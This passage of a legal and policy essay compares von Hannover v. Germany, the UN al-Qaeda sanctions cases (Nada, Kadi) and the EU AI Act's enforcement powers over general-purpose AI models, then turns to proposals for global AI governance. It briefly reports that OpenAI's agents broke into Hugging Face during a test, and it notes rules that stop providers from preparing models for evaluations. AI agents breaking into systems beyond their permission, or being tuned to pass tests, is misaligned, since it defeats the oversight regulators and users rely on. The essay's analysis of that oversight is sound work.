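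Germany's Federal Court of Justice gave her a little more protection in 1995, ruling that even a very famous person could object to photographs taken in a secluded place where she clearly wanted to be alone, such as the far end of a restaurant courtyard. In 1999 the Federal Constitutional Court also ruled for her on three pictures that included her children, but the magazines won on nearly everything else. The German judges reasoned that entertainment helps people form opinions, and that the public had a legitimate interest in how she behaved in public.

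She complained to Strasbourg in June 2000. No German official had taken or published the photographs, so she argued that Germany had failed to protect her. The judges accepted that the Convention's right to private life, in Article 8, can require a state to protect people from each other as well as to leave them alone. Lawyers call the duty to protect a positive obligation. The state has some discretion in how it fulfils this duty, and here it also had to respect the freedom of the press.

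On 24 June 2004 seven judges unanimously found that Germany had breached Article 8. In their view, the decisive factor was whether the pictures contributed to a debate of general interest, and they thought the pictures plainly did not. They also found the German test too vague, because the applicant could not know in advance which places counted as secluded and had to prove afterwards that she had been in one.

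Judge Ireneu Cabral Barreto agreed with the result but not with all the reasoning. He thought the public did have a right to information about such a prominent person, and he would have allowed the pictures of her shopping. His objection shows that much depended on the judges' view of what the public needs to know, a question the German courts had also considered carefully.

### What Germany paid and what the magazines lost

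The 2004 judgment left compensation open. Von Hannover had claimed €50,000 for the harm and about €143,000 in costs. In 2005 Germany agreed to pay her €10,000 for the harm and €105,000 in costs.

The magazines paid nothing under the Strasbourg judgment. Burda and an association of magazine publishers had submitted comments, but neither was a party. The Strasbourg court cannot annul a national judgment, and German law did not then allow a civil case to be reopened because of a Strasbourg ruling, so the judgments the publishers had won in the 1990s stood.

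They lost some of their freedom in later cases. In March 2007 the Federal Court of Justice stopped relying on the "par excellence" category and asked instead whether a picture and its article together informed the public about a matter of general interest. It banned two holiday photographs of von Hannover and her husband, but allowed a third because the article discussed Prince Rainier's illness and how his family was dealing with it. The Constitutional Court accepted the new test in 2008.

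Von Hannover complained about the third photograph and lost in Strasbourg in February 2012. The judges found that the German courts, which had changed their test, had now balanced the two rights properly. She lost again in September 2013, over a photograph in an article about wealthy people who rent out their holiday homes.

### When a state answers for a company

Germany did not count as the publisher of the photographs, because international law does not normally treat a private company's conduct as the state's own. But a state can be responsible for failing to prevent or stop that conduct. To establish this, a claimant must show not only harm but also that the state had a duty to act and did too little.

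The harm can also cross a border. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and trees in the American state of Washington. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitrate, and in 1941 the tribunal held Canada responsible. It reasoned that a state may not allow its territory to be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence proves the injury. It ordered Canada to pay compensation and set detailed limits on how the smelter could operate.

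The Trail case is the closer parallel for a developer whose model causes harm abroad, because the tribunal held Canada responsible for harm that a company based there had caused in another country. But the tribunal could decide the case only because Canada had consented. In Strasbourg, von Hannover didn't need Germany's consent to sue it, because Germany had already accepted the court's jurisdiction.

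### How the Security Council binds every member

The Security Council has wider powers under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Under Article 39 it decides whether something threatens international peace. If so, it can order sanctions and other measures short of force under Article 41. All UN members agreed in Article 25 to carry out its decisions, so they must comply even with decisions they opposed or had no vote on. Article 103 gives their obligations under the Charter priority over those under any other treaty.

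In October 1999, after al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in East Africa, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on the Taliban government of Afghanistan, which was sheltering Osama bin Laden. It set up a committee of all fifteen Council members to oversee the sanctions. In December 2000 it extended the sanctions to bin Laden, al-Qaeda and their associates, and told the committee to keep a list, which can include companies as well as people.

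A state proposes a name, and the committee decides by consensus. The committee then notifies the other states, which must implement the listing in their own law. Switzerland did so through an ordinance with the listed names in an annex. Anyone in Switzerland who held a listed person's money had to freeze it and report it to the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs, and nobody was allowed to give that person more.

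Changes still reach national authorities this way. The UN Security Council (2026) informed states' UN missions of amendments to the list on 18 August 2026. The United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026) reports that the asset freeze, travel ban and arms embargo stopped applying to seven entries when the committee removed them in May 2026.

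### Youssef Nada

Youssef Nada, an Italian and Egyptian businessman born in 1931, had lived since 1970 in Campione d'Italia. This Italian enclave of 1.6 square kilometres lies inside the Swiss canton of Ticino, across Lake Lugano from the rest of Italy. Nada chaired Bank Al Taqwa and was its main shareholder.

According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Nada v. Switzerland* (2012), Swiss prosecutors began investigating Nada on 24 October 2001, six weeks after the attacks on New York and Washington. On 7 November the American president blocked the bank's assets. Two days later, at the request of the United States, the UN committee listed Nada and several organisations associated with him without hearing him first.

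In January 2002 the Council also banned listed people from entering or crossing other countries. Nada could not leave Campione without crossing Switzerland, but he kept using a special border permit until October 2003, when Ticino revoked it after criticism from UN monitors. From then on he could not lawfully travel even to the rest of Italy. In March 2004 Swiss authorities rejected his request to enter the country for medical treatment and to see his lawyers.

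On 31 May 2005 the Swiss prosecutor discontinued the investigation because the accusations were unsubstantiated. Nada asked Switzerland to take him off its own list. The government replied that it could not do so while he was on the UN's list. It also could not apply to the committee on his behalf, because only his state of citizenship or residence could do that.

In December 2006 the Council created an office, the "focal point", where listed people could apply directly for removal. Nada applied in April 2007 and was refused in October. The office would not tell him which state had proposed his listing or why. It disclosed only that a state, which it did not name, opposed his removal.

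The Swiss Federal Court dismissed his appeal that November. It acknowledged that he was in effect under house arrest and had no effective remedy, but considered itself bound by Articles 25 and 103. It would have refused to apply a Council decision only if the decision violated jus cogens, the few rules no state may depart from, such as the ban on torture. It did not count the right to a fair trial among those rules.

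The Federal Court thought that preventive sanctions should end when a person is acquitted or the case against them is discontinued, and that Switzerland could at least send the committee the results of its investigation. Switzerland waited until 2 September 2009 to do so. The committee removed Nada from the list three weeks later, more than four years after Swiss prosecutors had closed their case.

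### What Switzerland did wrong

On 12 September 2012 the Strasbourg court's Grand Chamber unanimously found that Switzerland had violated Nada's right to private and family life. It accepted that the Council's resolution expressly required a travel ban. But it thought Switzerland had "limited but nevertheless real" latitude in carrying out the ban, and should have done more to adapt it to an elderly man with health problems who was confined to a tiny enclave. Switzerland could have helped him seek wider exemptions, encouraged Italy to request his removal from the list, and told the committee sooner that its investigation had found nothing.

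The judges also found that he had lacked an effective remedy, because no Swiss court had examined whether the restrictions violated his rights. They rejected his claim that the ban amounted to detention. He had not claimed damages, but Switzerland had to pay €30,000 towards his legal costs. Neither the United States nor the Security Council was a party to the case.

Three of the judges agreed that Switzerland had violated his right to private life but disagreed that it had latitude over the travel ban. They thought the resolution gave states no choice outside its narrow exceptions, and they faulted Switzerland for not taking the steps still open to it. Their reading of the resolution seems better. The majority's approach let the court avoid deciding whether the Charter or the Convention prevails, but it gives little help to a state that has used every exception and still has to impose an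 unfair sanction.

It is also doubtful that an earlier letter from Switzerland would have freed Nada. Italy had asked the committee to remove him from the list in July 2008 because its own case against him had been dismissed, and the committee refused ten days later. The United States asked for his removal in July 2009. Since the committee worked by consensus and the United States had originally proposed listing him, its change of position probably mattered more than the Swiss letter.

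The European Court of Human Rights went further in 2016, in a case about Khalaf Al-Dulimi and a Panamanian company he managed. The UN had listed both under its sanctions on Saddam Hussein's former government in Iraq, and Switzerland wanted to confiscate their assets. The court held that Swiss courts should have checked that the listings were not arbitrary, since the UN resolutions did not expressly prevent such a check. A dissenting judge thought this argument was "arguable in Nada" but went too far here.

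### The Kadi judgments

The EU's courts were more willing to block a listing. The UN committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001, and an EU regulation froze his assets in every member state. In 2005 the Court of First Instance said it would review the regulation only for violations of jus cogens.

The Court of Justice overturned that ruling in September 2008. It reviewed the EU regulation, not the UN resolution behind it, and reasoned that EU measures are open to review even when they carry out a Security Council decision. The EU had told Kadi nothing about the evidence against him, so he could not defend himself and no court could check the allegations. The Court annulled the regulation as it applied to him but left the freeze in place for three months to let the EU correct its procedure.

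The European Commission then sent Kadi the UN committee's summary of reasons, considered his comments and kept the freeze. He sued again and won in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld that result in July 2013. The court required at least one of the stated reasons to have a sufficiently solid factual basis, and nobody had produced evidence for any of them. The UN had already removed him from its list in October 2012.

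The objection to *Kadi* is that sanctions work only if every country applies them. If one court can lift a freeze, a person who does finance terrorism can keep money in that court's jurisdiction. The Swiss Federal Court gave this as a reason for deferring to the Security Council. If the second judgment had come while Kadi was still listed, the UN Charter would have required EU member states to freeze assets that EU law had released. But in 2008 nobody independent had examined the evidence, which weakens the argument for deference.

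### The Ombudsperson and delisting today

In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the al-Qaeda list, which now also covers Islamic State. Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia, held the post when he wrote the office's 2024 report. A request goes through these stages:

1. **Gathering information.** The Ombudsperson asks the state that proposed the listing, and others with relevant knowledge, for evidence and for their views. This normally takes about four months.
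2. **Dialogue.** The Ombudsperson puts the allegations to the listed person and often interviews them, normally over two months.
3. **Report.** The Ombudsperson sends the committee an analysis and a recommendation. The test is whether there is still a reasonable and credible basis for the listing, which is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt.
4. **Decision.** If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end after 60 days unless all fifteen members agree to keep them or one refers the case to the Security Council. If the recommendation is to keep the listing, it stays.

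The last stage reverses the rule that kept Nada on the list. One state can no longer block a removal in the committee by objecting, although it can still send the case to the Council. The committee is not known to have overridden a recommendation to remove someone.

Malanjum (2024) reported in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* that the committee had granted 71 of the 102 removal requests that had completed the process, taking 66 people and 28 organisations off the list. He thought many listed people did not know about the procedure, which might explain why few applied.

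The committee now also publishes its reasons for listing someone, which Nada could not obtain. For example, when it listed an alleged finance officer of al-Qaeda in Iraq on 26 March 2026, it put a summary of the case against him online (UN Security Council, 2026).

The Ombudsperson still depends on states for evidence, some of it secret. Malanjum had 22 standing arrangements for access to classified information, but seven states did not answer his requests in the two cases completed during the six months his report covered. He also lacked some of a judge's independence. In remarks published by the United Nations (2023), he complained that he had no managerial authority over the staff who supported his office. The Council has renewed the mandate only until June 2027, and people on its other sanctions lists still have to use a focal point instead.

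### Speed, reach and fairness

The Security Council can act much faster than the Strasbourg court. The Council's committee listed Nada two days after the United States had blocked his bank's assets, while von Hannover won in Strasbourg eleven years after the first photographs appeared. Getting off the list was slow for Nada, but it should now take most listed people about a year if the Ombudsperson supports them.

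The Security Council's decisions also apply in far more countries than the European Court's judgments. The UN has 193 members and the European Convention 46, and neither the United States nor China belongs to the Convention. Someone harmed by an American AI model could not complain to the European Court that the United States had failed to regulate the developer. A person in Germany could complain that Germany had failed to protect its residents from the model, but would usually have to go through the German courts first.

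The European Court of Human Rights is fairer than the UN sanctions list, because both sides see the evidence and argue before independent judges. The company whose conduct is in dispute is not a party to the case, but it also faces no penalty there. A company on the UN list can lose access to its money without a hearing, and the Ombudsperson examines the case only afterwards.

The UN Security Council and the European Court of Human Rights both need states to cooperate. Germany's courts changed their test within three years, but the European Court could not have changed it for them. A state that disagrees with a UN listing can also resist. In March 2010 a Swiss parliamentary committee, citing Nada's case, asked the government to tell the Security Council that Switzerland would stop applying some sanctions against individuals.

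The five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each veto a Chapter VII resolution. Once a sanctions list exists, any of the fifteen members of the committee that oversees it can block a new name. The leading frontier AI developers are mostly American or Chinese, so their home states could block UN sanctions against them. Unless the UN Charter changed, the same veto would limit any new UN body on AI that relied on the Council to enforce its decisions.

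## The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose AI model, wherever the developer is based, and demand that it take the model off the European market. Neither the United States nor China can veto these measures, although both can veto UN sanctions.

The Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models come from the EU AI Act of 2024. Under the Act, a company is a "provider" if it develops such a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amended text, shows that Article 2 covers providers established inside or outside the Union.

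### What providers must do

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 53* sets four main duties for every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its limits, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights and architecture is exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

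Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, such as help with making biological weapons or a loss of human control over the model. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a threshold the Commission can change. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must also:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
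- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

A provider can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that it complies. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Companies that do not sign have to show the Commission in some other way that they comply.

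The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so two models from one company can have different deadlines.

### Why the Commission enforces these duties

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the chapter on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to its AI Office. A national authority can ask the Commission to act but cannot itself fine a provider under that chapter. Companies that build on a model can also complain to the Commission about the model's provider.

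Because only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, a provider has the same enforcer whether it has an office in Dublin, in Paris or nowhere in the Union. This avoids the problem that led to Italy losing its fine against OpenAI. It also means that 27 national authorities do not each have to find people who can test a frontier model.

National authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots that contain a model, but the Commission's AI Office supervises some. In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office has exclusive power over a system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the model. It also supervises AI built into the very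 large platforms and search engines covered by the Digital Services Act.

OpenAI's own chatbot therefore normally falls under the AI Office, whereas a recruitment tool that a German firm builds on OpenAI's model falls under a German authority. The exceptions include systems for critical infrastructure, courts, police and border control, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. If a national authority suspects a breach in a system under the AI Office, it can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act.

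The Omnibus also gave the AI Office stronger powers over these systems than the Commission has over models. They include on-site inspections and, under the new Article 75c, penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to comply. The Office can impose the same fines as national authorities, up to 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices. Since 2 December 2026 those practices have included supplying systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

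The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but not the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

### From a request for information to a fine

The Commission can begin with an optional, informal "structured dialogue". Its first formal tool is a request for information under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The provider must answer, and remains responsible if its lawyers send incomplete or misleading information.

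If a provider's answers are not enough to assess compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the board of national representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

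Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, the European Commission can ask for a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access the provider gives its own employees. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing, which could let the provider prepare the model for the tests.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article requires a withdrawal to be "necessary and appropriate" but does not require an evaluation first. A provider can instead offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

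In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, even before it opens proceedings. The Commission needs only a provisional finding of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention interim measures. They authorise the Commission to set detailed rules for evaluations and the procedure for fines, and a provider could argue that blocking a model goes beyond those powers. The argument has some force, but no court has considered it.

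Before fining a provider, the Commission opens proceedings and sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The provider can see the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed, but generally only its outside lawyers and experts can see the full, unredacted file. So in a dispute about how a model behaves, the provider's own engineers, who know the model best, may be unable to read some of the evidence.

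The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each formal step, including a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. The period stops running while a case about the Commission's decision is before the EU courts.

### How large a fine can be

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, a fine cannot exceed 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a turnover T in euros, the cap is:

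cap = max(0.03 × T, 15,000,000)

The two limits meet where 3% of turnover equals €15 million, which is at €500 million.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €400 million | €12 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

The fixed limit of €15 million can be a heavy burden for a small provider, as it is 15% of turnover for a company with a turnover of €100 million. For a large provider, the maximum fine is about eleven days' sales. EU competition law allows fines of up to 10% of turnover and the DSA up to 6%, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €2 billion under competition law or €1.2 billion under the DSA.

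For a fast-growing company, the maximum fine also depends on which year's turnover counts. If "preceding" means the year before the decision, as it does in competition cases, a provider whose turnover doubles during the investigation faces twice the maximum fine.

The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can impose a fine for breaching the Act's duties, ignoring a request for information, answering one misleadingly, refusing access to a model or failing to carry out a requested measure. When it sets the amount, the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted and any commitments the provider has made, including under the code of practice.

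### Review by the EU courts

A provider can challenge any of the Commission's decisions under the Act in the EU courts, as companies do in competition cases. The courts have unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so they can lower or raise the amount the Commission set. They can generally only uphold or annul a decision to restrict a model.

Challenging a Commission decision in court does not suspend it. The provider has to ask a judge to do that, as HB did in the ice cream case. HB's freezers were just as useful after five years of litigation, but a frontier model may be obsolete within a year. If the judge refused to suspend an order to withdraw the model, the provider could win its case after the model was already obsolete.

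### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

According to Mondaq, the Commission sent two sets of questions. One set covered the security of models, independent external evaluations and how providers monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Arab 48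 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients but, unlike Mondaq, says all 30 received questions about safety.

Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". This title could mislead a recipient, because a company may decline to answer a simple request from the AI Office about an AI system. Article 91 makes no such exception for providers of models, and Article 101 allows a fine for not replying.

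The requests came a few weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that providers should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission was also building secure environments to test advanced models itself (etailment, 2026, *EU-Kommission*).

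In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. By early December it was not known to have evaluated a model under Article 92, requested measures, opened proceedings or fined anyone under these rules. It is therefore too early to tell how willing it is to use its stronger powers, and a request for information does not mean the Commission has found a breach.

### If a national court has already dismissed a claim

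Suppose a publisher sues a developer in a German court for training a model on its articles, and the court dismisses the claim because it considers the training lawful. If the Commission then investigates how the developer handles copyright, does the dismissal protect the developer?

Often there would be no real conflict. The German court would decide whether the developer had infringed the publisher's rights, while the Commission would assess whether the developer had an adequate policy for respecting copyright, including for publishers that had opted out of training. A developer could lack an adequate policy and still not have infringed this publisher's rights, perhaps because the publisher had never opted out.

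A conflict is more likely if a national court and the Commission both have to apply the Act itself. A competitor might sue a developer for unfair competition, arguing that the developer's training summary is too vague, and lose because the judge finds the summary detailed enough under Article 53. The Commission might find the same summary inadequate. The conflict would be sharper if a court ordered a developer to keep supplying a model to a business customer and the Commission then asked the developer to withdraw it. The court's order would closely resemble the injunction that protected HB's freezers.

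In competition law, Article 16 of Regulation 1/2003 forbids national courts from contradicting the Commission. Neither the AI Act nor the implementing regulation has an equivalent rule for general-purpose models. The EU did include such a rule in the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, two 2022 laws that the Commission also enforces. A developer could therefore argue that lawmakers deliberately left it out of the AI Act.

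The rule probably applies anyway. The Court of Justice decided *Masterfoods* before Regulation 1/2003 existed, and relied on the treaties. Some of its grounds are settled law in every field of EU law, including the presumption that EU acts are lawful and the duty of national courts to cooperate with the EU. It is also settled that res judicata would not normally bind the Commission, because the Commission would not have been a party to the German lawsuit.

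The rest is inference, and not all of it is equally certain. A national court's dismissal of a private lawsuit against a developer seems very unlikely to stop the Commission. The Commission's role under the AI Act comes from legislation, whereas in *Masterfoods* it came from the treaty, but Article 88 makes the Commission the only enforcer of these duties. If a private lawsuit in one member state could block it, nobody could enforce them against that developer anywhere in the Union.

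A national court would probably also have to avoid contradicting an existing Commission decision. Article 93, however, refers to the Commission "requesting" measures, whereas *Masterfoods* concerned a formal decision. The EU courts usually look at an act's legal effects rather than its name, and a provider that ignores an Article 93 request risks a fine. The courts would therefore probably treat the request as binding, especially if the Commission issued it as a decision.

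The least certain question is whether a national court would have to wait for the Commission to finish an investigation. The duty to wait comes from competition cases, in which the Commission and national courts apply the same treaty articles to the same agreement. A judge in a copyright case who has not been asked to apply the AI Act has little reason to wait for the AI Office.

The Commission must follow the Court of Justice. If the German court asked the Court of Justice what EU copyright law means and then dismissed the claim, the dismissal would not bind the Commission in its own case, but the Court of Justice's answer would. The judgment in *Like Company v. Google*, still pending after the Advocate General's opinion of November 2026, could therefore limit what the Commission can demand of developers, depending on how much the judges decide about training.

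A Commission decision to close a case gives a developer only limited protection. Under Article 6 of the implementing regulation, the Commission closes proceedings if it finds no grounds for a fine, but it can reopen them for listed reasons, including misleading information, broken commitments and a significant change in the risks a model poses. The last reason suits AI because people can discover a dangerous capability months after a model's release. This ground for reopening also means the developer never gets a final ruling that the model complies.

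### When a second penalty would be double punishment

The ban on double punishment in Article 50 of the EU Charter would not help the developer in the German example, because a private infringement claim is not a criminal case.

The rule against double jeopardy could matter if a national regulator had already fined the developer. Suppose a data protection authority fines a company for training a model on people's medical records, a court annuls the fine because it finds no breach, and the Commission then wants to fine the company over the same training. The EU courts would very probably treat the Commission's fine as criminal under this rule, as they do with large competition fines, because it can reach 3% of worldwide turnover and is meant to punish and deter.

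Even if the material facts were the same, the Commission could impose a fine under the conditions set in *bpost*. It should be easy to show that the two laws have different aims, because the GDPR protects personal data and the AI Act's systemic-risk rules protect the public from large-scale harm. Coordinating the two cases and their penalties could be harder. For AI systems, the Act requires authorities to consider earlier fines for the same conduct when setting a new one. Article 101 contains no such requirement for models, only a general duty to be proportionate. A provider could use that gap to challenge a second fine, though the Commission could fill it by working closely with the other authority.

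National authorities cannot impose fines under the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models, so the stricter *Nordzucker* rule, which applies when two authorities enforce the same law, should rarely matter for these models.

Past cases imply three limits on this protection. A court that annuls a fine only because the authority lacked competence, as the Rome court did for OpenAI, has not acquitted the company. An acquittal outside the Union, for example in California, does not count under Article 50. And the article restricts punishment, so it probably would not stop the Commission from having a dangerous model withdrawn. No court has yet applied any of this to the AI Act.

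### Developers outside Europe

A provider based outside the Union must appoint an authorised representative inside it before putting a model on the market. The AI Office can write to the representative instead of the provider. According to RGPD's *Article 54*, a representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why. The provider would then need a new representative to keep complying.

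The representative makes the provider easier to reach but does not guarantee payment of a fine. Article 101 allows fines only against providers, so the Commission probably could not collect from the representative. The Commission could use the courts of any member state to seize a provider's European assets, including money owed by European customers. American courts would very likely refuse to collect the fine, as they generally do with foreign penalties.

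Losing the European market would usually cost a large developer more than the maximum fine. A company with a turnover of €20 billion that earns a fifth of it in the Union would face a maximum fine of €600 million, equal to about 55 days of its European sales. If the company withdrew its only model from the Union for a year, it could lose up to €4 billion in sales.

The strength of the threat depends on how a company distributes its model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can block European users within hours. If the developer has published the weights, people in Europe may already have copies that a recall cannot retrieve. The Commission could still tell the developer to stop offering the model in the Union, but it would have little leverage over a developer that earned nothing there.

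A developer can also respond by treating Europe separately. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews arguments for and against the view that EU rules will spread. One argument is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and write the extra documents only for Europe, so other countries gain little. The opposing argument is that the code of practice's safety measures concern the model itself, and maintaining a safer version for Europe and a less safe one for everyone else would be expensive. Both arguments are plausible because they describe different duties. A company can easily produce a training summary for one market, but protecting the model's weights from theft benefits everyone.

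Other countries are far from sharing the Commission's work of overseeing model developers. Schwab and colleagues examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, and found that none of the nineteen legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

### American retaliation

The developers' home governments can also respond. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. It found that X had misled users with blue check marks that anyone could buy without real verification, kept an inadequate archive of advertisements and restricted researchers' access to data. X had 60 working days to say how it would fix the check marks and 90 to submit a plan for the other two problems.

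Vice-President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio condemned the fine as an attack on Americans' speech, although the breaches mainly concerned transparency. Later that month the United States barred five Europeans who had supported regulating technology companies, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner. Another, Imran Ahmed, is a British campaigner who lives lawfully in the United States with his American wife and child. *December 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2026) reports that a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining or deporting him.

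The US government also threatened trade measures. In September 2025, after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, President Trump threatened an investigation that could lead to tariffs. That December his trade representative warned of fees or restrictions on European service companies and named several, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral.

The Commission has continued to enforce its digital laws despite these threats. In January 2026 it opened a DSA investigation into X over sexualised images made with Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In July it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, and by mid-September Google had changed how it displays search results to avoid favouring its own services, etailment reports.

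The AI Act could provoke a stronger reaction, because the American government considers AI leadership a strategic interest. Anton Leicht, a critic of the EU's approach whom Schwab and colleagues cite, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. The information requests are a weak test of his view, because answering them is almost no burden for a large developer. The Commission would face much more pressure if it tried to withdraw a leading American model that European companies relied on.

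## Proposals for a global body over frontier AI developers

The European Commission can fine a frontier developer because EU law gives it power over companies. No body with worldwide membership has that power. Arrangements beyond the EU bind states, give advice or record companies' promises. During 2026, political leaders and some developers asked for stronger arrangements.

### What exists already

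The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation that includes the Strasbourg court, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Schwab and colleagues call it the only binding international treaty on AI. It takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. The United States signed in 2024, but signing alone does not oblige a state to carry out the convention. Eleven states from outside the Council helped negotiate the text, but none were from Africa or mainland East Asia, so China took no part in the negotiations.

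A state that joins the convention must ensure that its public authorities use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, it can either apply the convention's rules or address the risks in some other suitable way. Member states report to a conference of the parties and settle disagreements by negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention creates no court and no power to fine companies. It also does little about the particular risks of frontier models, because its article on risk management covers AI systems in general. Eight jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' survey had negotiated or signed it, but this gave none of them a duty aimed at general-purpose models.

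In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting for exchanging views. The panel's 40 experts summarise the evidence but may not prescribe policy, and the panel cannot inspect developers or give them orders. It released a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control on 21 September 2026, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

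Eight days later President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". A company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it might face a claim under American consumer law for deceiving the public, but that would be ordinary national enforcement.

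Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions and found that eleven had a body that evaluates AI models, but only one of these, the European AI Office, could act on its findings. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models that companies choose to submit and cannot make a developer change one. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's statutes, official gazettes and regulatory guidance, and copied out every provision on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions or incident reporting. They accepted only primary texts and recorded an absence only after completing a search. Experts on each jurisdiction then checked the results.

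The survey covers only formal legal powers. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", so an institute without legal powers may still have influence. The researchers also based their categories partly on the AI Act, which makes the EU look better in some of their comparisons, though probably not in this one. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six were in binding law, and two of those applied to the company that built the model. One is in the AI Act and the other is in South Korea's 2025 framework act, although the survey's summary does not count the Korean provision as a binding duty to evaluate.

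### Certifying states

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave companies to national regulators. The scheme would work in five steps:

1. Member states agree on minimum safety standards for civilian frontier AI.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator supervises the developers there.
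3. The organisation checks whether the state's rules and supervision meet the standards, and certifies the state if they do.
4. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also stop exporting specialised chips to those states.
5. After a transition period, a state has to have these trade limits in its own law to keep its certificate.

The last step addresses a familiar weakness of sanctions. A state that restricts trade loses business, so it is tempted to leave the restrictions to others. Under this scheme, a state that did not enforce the limits would lose its own certificate and, with it, access to the other members' markets. Trager and colleagues argue that states could then avoid enforcement only by acting together.

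Leaving national regulators to oversee developers also protects trade secrets, since no foreign inspector has to see a company's models. A state without its own experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies. The scheme excludes military AI. A small group of states could start it and admit others later.

### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

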